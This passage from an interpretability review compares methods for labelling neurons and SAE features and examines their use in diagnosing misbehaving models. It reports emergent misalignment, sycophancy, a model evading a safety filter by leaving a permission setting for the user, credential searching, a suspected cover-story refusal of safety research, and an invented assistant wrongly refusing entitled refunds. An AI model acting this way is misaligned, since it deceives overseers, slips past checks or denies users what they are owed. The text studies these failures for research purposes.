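$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(w,v)$$

Here $z$ holds the logits of $v$, and $\lambda$ balances two aims. The first term rewards a vector that affects only a few tokens, and the rest penalises a vector that points away from the original neuron. ROTATE then hides the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times in the main experiments. The resulting vectors are called vocabulary channels.

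A language model labels each channel using the channel's 50 strongest tokens and its top activating passages from 2 million tokens of the Pile. Using a different corpus would not change the channels, but it could change their labels.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. A channel passed if 40 sentences written to fit its label activated the neuron significantly more than 40 neutral ones. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33–49% for the closest SAE features and 17–25% for a random baseline. Removing a channel from the weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the passages that matched that channel and left it almost unchanged on the others. This is good evidence that the channels are real parts of the neuron, but at least 29% of the labels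 in every layer failed the sentence test.

The researchers then merged the channel labels into longer descriptions of 150 Llama neurons and compared them with Transluce's labels and with descriptions based on both exemplars and vocabulary projection. A judge saw a passage that activated the neuron and chose which of two descriptions explained it better. The researchers ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the descriptions, and counted it as a tie if the judge changed its choice.

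Overall, ROTATE won two to three times as often as its rivals. Its lead was largest on passages ranked between 100th and 500th in the Pile, where it won 63–69% of comparisons with Transluce's labels. It clearly beat the combination of exemplars and projection on web text from another corpus, FineWeb, but nearly tied with it on the top 100 Pile passages. This pattern suggests that exemplar labels describe a neuron's strongest activations well and its moderate ones poorly, which is a reason to sample beyond the top few passages with any method.

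The judge saw only passages that activated the neuron, so the test measures recall and does not penalise descriptions that are too broad. Each ROTATE description merges the labels of at least 25 channels, while the combined rival was written under an instruction to be concise. A description that mentions more subjects is more likely to match any given passage. The results show that ROTATE covers more of a neuron's behaviour, but a fair test would also include passages that do not activate the neuron.

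### Resampling and formal guarantees

The stability check that van der Ben and colleagues propose for scores has a counterpart for labels. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original one, with repeats allowed, and label the neuron again. After 100 rounds, they count how often each label appeared and collect the most frequent labels until the set accounts for at least 95 of the rounds, which gives a short list of candidates instead of one label.

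They tested this on image models with two methods that choose each label from a fixed list of concepts. For neurons in ResNet-50, the most frequent label appeared in 67% of rounds with one method and 79% with the other. With the second method, the figure was 91% in one newer network and 28% in another. A researcher who labelled that last network only once would have had little idea how arbitrary the labels were.

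In one test, the 100 rounds added about 30% to the running time, because the image model needed to process the dataset only once. Language-model labels would cost more, since each round needs a new call to the explainer. At the $200 per million features that Paulo and colleagues reported, 100 rounds would cost about $20,000 per million features. The researcher would also need a rule to decide when two differently worded labels mean the same thing.

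Yan and colleagues also prove limits on how wrong a label's measured score can be. Suppose the score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the label correctly predicts whether the unit is active. For $n$ independent inputs and a fixed list of $|C|$ candidate labels, the measured and true accuracy of every candidate differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 passages and $\delta$ = 5%, the limit is 0.023. The label with the best measured accuracy is then at most 0.046 worse than the best on the list.

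Accuracy means little for a unit that is inactive on 99.9% of text, because the label "nothing" would be 99.9% accurate. Precision (which Yan and colleagues call recall) is more useful, but then $n$ counts only the passages that fit the label. With 100 such passages, the limit grows to 0.23, and with 10 it grows to 0.73, which is so loose that it guarantees almost nothing. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare concepts, where it is most needed.

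These guarantees hold only for inputs from the same distribution as the sample, because the proof defines a label's true score as its score on that distribution. The theorem could correctly guarantee a high score for "song titles" as a label for BERT's neuron 221 on Quora questions, and for "historical events" as a label for the same neuron on Wikipedia. Resampling has the same limitation. Most resamples of the Quora questions would still have song titles at the top, so the label would look stable.

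The guarantee can be extended to a second corpus. For accuracy, the extension adds the total variation distance between the two corpora, which runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). But Bolukbasi and colleagues' classifier distinguished their corpora with high accuracy, so the distance between them must be close to 1, and the extended guarantee would allow almost any accuracy on the second corpus.

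The theorem also assumes that the list of candidates exists before anyone looks at the data, so it doesn't directly apply when a language model writes a label after reading the exemplars. A researcher can avoid this problem by fixing the label first and then scoring it on fresh passages. With one label and 1,000 fresh passages, the bound on the error in measured accuracy is 0.043.

Yan and colleagues calculate the chance that the list of candidates from resampling includes the right label, assuming that the right label is available and clearly beats the alternatives. They treat the 100 rounds as independent, but every round draws on the same dataset. If that dataset is unrepresentative, the same error can appear in every round, so the real chance may be lower than they calculate.

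### Cost, text and remaining failures

| Method | Main cost per unit | Text needed | Failure still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars from several corpora | One search and one explainer call per corpus | Every corpus searched | A trigger is absent from all of them |
| Passages from the whole activation range, with near misses | More passages for the explainer to read | At least one corpus | The label becomes too broad, or the corpus has no near misses |
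| PRISM | Clustering 1,000 passages and five explainer calls | C4 | A trigger lies outside the top 1%, or one trigger gets five labels |
| NeuronScope | Up to 40 scored candidates per label | Chat and web text | Labels overlap, or a trigger occurs only in other text |
| Feature textualization | 5,000 optimisation steps | None | The input resembles no real word |
| Vocabulary projection | One matrix multiplication and one explainer call | None | The label describes the unit's effect and misses its triggers |
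| Token change | Two runs on 32 short prompts and one explainer call | 1,024 tokens | The effect differs in other contexts |
| ROTATE | 50 optimisations per weight vector, and a label for each channel | None for the channels, 2 million tokens for their labels | The merged description covers too much |
| Resampling | About 100 explainer calls | One corpus | The label is stable but fits only that corpus |

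Vocabulary projection takes little compute, so it can be run on any unit whose label matters. If its tokens agree with labels from two very different corpora, that is fairly strong evidence for the label, because the projection didn't use either corpus. Disagreement is harder to interpret. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared projection labels with exemplar labels for 100 Gemma 2 features where both labels had passed the input and output tests. Only 41% of the pairs were similar. In 23% the projection gave a broader version of the exemplar label, in another 23% the two labels described different aspects of the same feature, and in 13% they had no clear connection. A mismatch is therefore a reason to test the unit on more text before discarding either label.

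## Using feature labels to diagnose a model that misbehaved

After a model misbehaves, an investigator can look up which features were active during the failure, read their labels and infer a cause. But the labels were usually written before the failure, and they may be based on text that looks nothing like the failing inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic published several such investigations in 2025 and 2026, and in most of them the investigators checked the labels against other evidence. In two of the OpenAI investigations, a label based only on web text would probably have misled the investigator.

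### The same features in web text and in chats

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied how a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's pretraining text and compared the features' average activations on 44 test questions before and after the fine-tuning.

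They took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most and *steered* with each one, adding the feature's direction to the model's activations to see how its answers changed. They then interpreted the ten features that produced the most misalignment by reading exemplars from two sources: WebText, a collection of web pages that the SAE was not trained on, and the chatbot conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

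OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) used the same method to study features that became less active after the bad fine-tuning. The post doesn't name the web and chat datasets it used. The last row of this table comes from that post, and the other rows come from Wang and colleagues.

| Name given to the feature | Strongest examples in web text | Strongest examples in chats |
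|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters | Jailbreaks, and passages the user called offensive |
| Sarcastic advice | Long passages of sarcastic bad advice | Requests for sarcasm, and the replies |
| Sarcasm/satire | Reports of other people's sarcasm | Requests for a sarcastic article, and the replies |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | Sarcastic prompts and role-play |
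| Assistant persona | Instructions and explanations | The marker that opens each of the assistant's replies |

(A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot ignore its rules.)

Wang and colleagues named the three sarcasm features mainly after their web exemplars, which make the features look quite different from each other. But in chats, all three respond most strongly to instructions to be sarcastic. An investigator who found the "sarcasm in fiction" feature active in a model that gives bad medical advice might start looking for short stories in the training data.

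Even the label "sarcasm" may not quite fit chats. The paper prints three chat examples for the "sarcastic advice" feature. In two of them, a chatbot writes the opposite of good advice, such as a description of a bad password, without sounding sarcastic.

The toxic persona's two sets of exemplars have more in common, but neither resembles the test questions, which include "I need money, and quick". Connecting the exemplars to the questions requires inferring that the feature represents a kind of character. Wang and colleagues tested this with 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 harmless instructions. The feature was more active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules than on other jailbreaks. It separated the two kinds with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, whereas a feature for jailbreaks in general would have scored close to 0.5.

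Steering gave evidence that the toxic persona feature helps cause the misalignment. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, but this is partly because the researchers had picked the feature from 1,000 candidates for its effect on the answers. Subtracting the direction made the misaligned models less harmful, which is more convincing evidence. The feature still can't be the whole explanation, since steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors.

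Adding the direction of the assistant persona feature brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model OpenAI tested, and this feature is the most active one on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Its web label, "instructional explanatory content", sounds harmless and not very relevant. OpenAI renamed the feature based on these results and two further comparisons of the model's answers.

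### When the web label names the wrong subject

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, found candidate causes without reading any labels. They collected good and bad answers from one model to the same prompts. For each feature, they estimated how much less likely an answer would become if the feature returned to its usual level:

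$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction, $a$ is the model's activation vector at a token, and $\bar{a}$ is the average vector over many prompts. The gradient $g$ measures how the loss on the answer changes as $a$ changes. A high value means the feature was unusually active and made the answer more likely. Subtracting the value for the good answers from the value for the bad ones picks out the features that favoured the bad answers.

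They did this for a model trained on inaccurate health information and for one that too readily endorsed users' beliefs. The same feature ranked first for both. GPT-5 read its top WebText passages and labelled it "long-form political argumentation", with further detail about policy and emotional public commentary.

An investigator with only that label might conclude that political writing had corrupted both models. But the words the feature promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it made a model's answers aggressive and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore called it the "provocative" feature. The first label had some basis, since political argument on the web is often provocative. But it described the subject of the exemplars and mostly left out their tone, which was what mattered for the two failures.

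It also matters whether researchers interpret features before or after steering. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sorted 200 features by their explanations, found that most had nothing obvious to do with alignment, and used this sorting to choose about 30 features per model for steering. This saves a lot of computation, but a feature labeled "long-form political argumentation" could easily have been left out. Wang and colleagues steered first and read the exemplars later, so a poor label couldn't remove a feature from the causal test.

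Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew which behaviour they were looking for, a language model could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief. An investigator auditing a model for a hidden objective, as in Anthropic's 2025 work, may not know what the bad behaviour is. Labels then matter more, because the investigator has no score for checking whether steering has made the problem better or worse.

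### Labels in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes using SAE features to search training transcripts for signs of deception, unsafe behaviour and similar problems. Anthropic chose many of the features with pairs of prompts, one showing the concept and the other not. It also discarded groups of transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction. This check is useful because it examines the feature in the text under investigation.

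The card displays each feature with its top-activating dataset examples, but its description of the SAE method doesn't name the dataset, which makes some interpretations hard to judge. In one episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool to do so, and it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, and Anthropic concluded that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong.

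That may be right, but if the feature's exemplars are apologies and confessions, we can't infer much from them about what activates it in a coding session. It might respond to any workaround after a failed attempt. Anthropic could measure the feature in sessions where the user had explicitly asked the model to empty the files. If it were just as active there, guilt would be a poor explanation.

In another episode, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script, so the model left a place for the user to add it later. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but a second tool, which turns activations into sentences, suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic drew a narrower conclusion here, that the features tracked the evasion of a check rather than a belief that evading it was wrong. The same caution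 should apply to the card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026), in which Anthropic summarises its interpretability work as evidence that the model is aware some of its actions are transgressive.

Inactive features are even weaker evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 refused a safety research task and gave an odd reason, Anthropic wondered whether the reason was a cover story. Features for harmful requests were already active on the user's prompt, which suggests the model considered the request harmful. Anthropic also found no new activity in features related to concealment or false excuses. This counts a little against a cover story, but a feature can stay inactive on text that fits its label, as Karne's Serbian sentences and the precision tests on GPT-2 XL both showed.

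### An invented case: refunds wrongly refused

Suppose a shop's support assistant sometimes refuses refunds that customers are entitled to, and a feature labelled "legal disclaimers" is active in most of these chats. The label came from web text, where warranty terms and liability notices activate the feature most strongly. The shop might conclude from the label that too much legal text has made the assistant overcautious, and spend a month rewriting its terms and conditions.

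The investigator first repeats the search in the assistant's own logs. The search should include successful chats as well as failures, because searching only the failures could only show what failed chats have in common. Of the 20 chats that activate the feature most strongly, 19 involve an angry customer, compared with only 15% of all chats. The investigator also reads chats in which the feature is about as active as it was in the wrongful refusals, since that level may be well below its maximum.

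In the assistant's logs, the feature's strongest examples are angry customers, so the "disclaimers" label from web text doesn't describe them. If disclaimers had come top in the logs too, the investigator could say that the label also fits the assistant's chats. Neither result would explain why the assistant refuses refunds.

The investigator next compares the two labels and looks for one that would cover both. Angry customers sometimes threaten to sue, so the feature might respond to legal disputes in general. It might instead be polysemantic and respond to disclaimers and anger separately. The investigator now has three possible labels for what the feature does in these chats: disclaimers, anger and legal disputes.

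To separate them, the investigator writes refund requests in the style of the logs, with 200 chats of each kind. Every customer is entitled to the refund. The results are invented.

| Customer | Disclaimer in the chat | Average activation | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | No | 7.8 | 39% |
| Angry | Yes | 8.1 | 41% |
| Calm | No | 0.4 | 5% |
| Calm | Yes | 1.9 | 6% |
| Calm, mentions a lawyer | No | 0.9 | 6% |

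Without a disclaimer, anger raises the activation by 7.4. A disclaimer raises it by 1.5 when the customer is calm, and a mention of a lawyer by 0.5. In refund chats like these, then, the feature responds mainly to anger, though "legal disclaimers" may still describe it well on web pages. If disclaimers had raised the activation and anger hadn't, the investigator would have needed another explanation for the angry customers in the logs, perhaps that the assistant quotes disclaimers to them more often.

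Wrongful refusals also follow anger, but the feature may not cause them, since anger could activate the feature and separately lead to refusals. To test this, the investigator reruns the angry chats with the feature held at its usual level for calm customers. For comparison, the investigator does the same with several random features that are about equally active, and includes some requests that the assistant should refuse.

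| Result of changing the feature | What the investigator can say |
|---|---|
| Lowering it leaves wrongful refusals at about 40% | The feature accompanies the refusals, with no evidence that it causes them |
| Lowering it reduces wrongful refusals but not correct ones, and random features have no such effect | The feature contributes to wrongful refusals of angry customers in these tests |
| Lowering it reduces correct refusals too | The feature affects refusals generally, or the change has made the assistant less careful |
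| Raising it makes the assistant refuse calm customers | A stronger activation is enough to cause some wrongful refusals |

A null result doesn't completely rule out the feature as a cause, because other features may carry the same information. Lowering and raising the feature can also lead to different conclusions about its role. Many of the features that helped OpenAI realign its misaligned models did little to misalign the original model when OpenAI suppressed them, so fixing a model by changing a feature doesn't prove that the feature caused the problem.

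An investigator should test a feature at several strengths, because testing only one can give the wrong sign for its effect. In a transcript where Mythos Preview searched for login credentials, Anthropic found that strengthening an "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the searching, because the model treated it as dangerous and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the idea never came up and the model did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad behaviour more common and greater strengthening made it rarer.

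Averages can also mislead, because an effect may come from only some of the inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an SAE feature that seemed important for a whole grammar task but mattered for only one of its sentence patterns. In the refund case, the effect might come entirely from customers who swear. The investigator should report results separately for different kinds of angry message, ideally on chats not used to choose the feature.

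A feature with a real effect may also explain only a small part of the problem. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that suppressing a feature for "fake or suspicious content" made the model misbehave more often in tests. But in 1,000 samples taken without any suppression, this feature and three related ones only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned. In the refund case, the investigator can check this by measuring how well the feature's activation predicts wrongful refusals in the unmodified logs, among customers who are equally angry.

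Suppose lowering the feature cuts wrongful refusals of angry customers from 40% to 12% and leaves correct refusals unchanged, while lowering random features has no effect. The investigator could then report that a feature responding mainly to anger in English refund chats causes many of the wrongful refusals in the test set. The remaining 12% is well above the 5% for calm customers, so something else about angry messages must also contribute.
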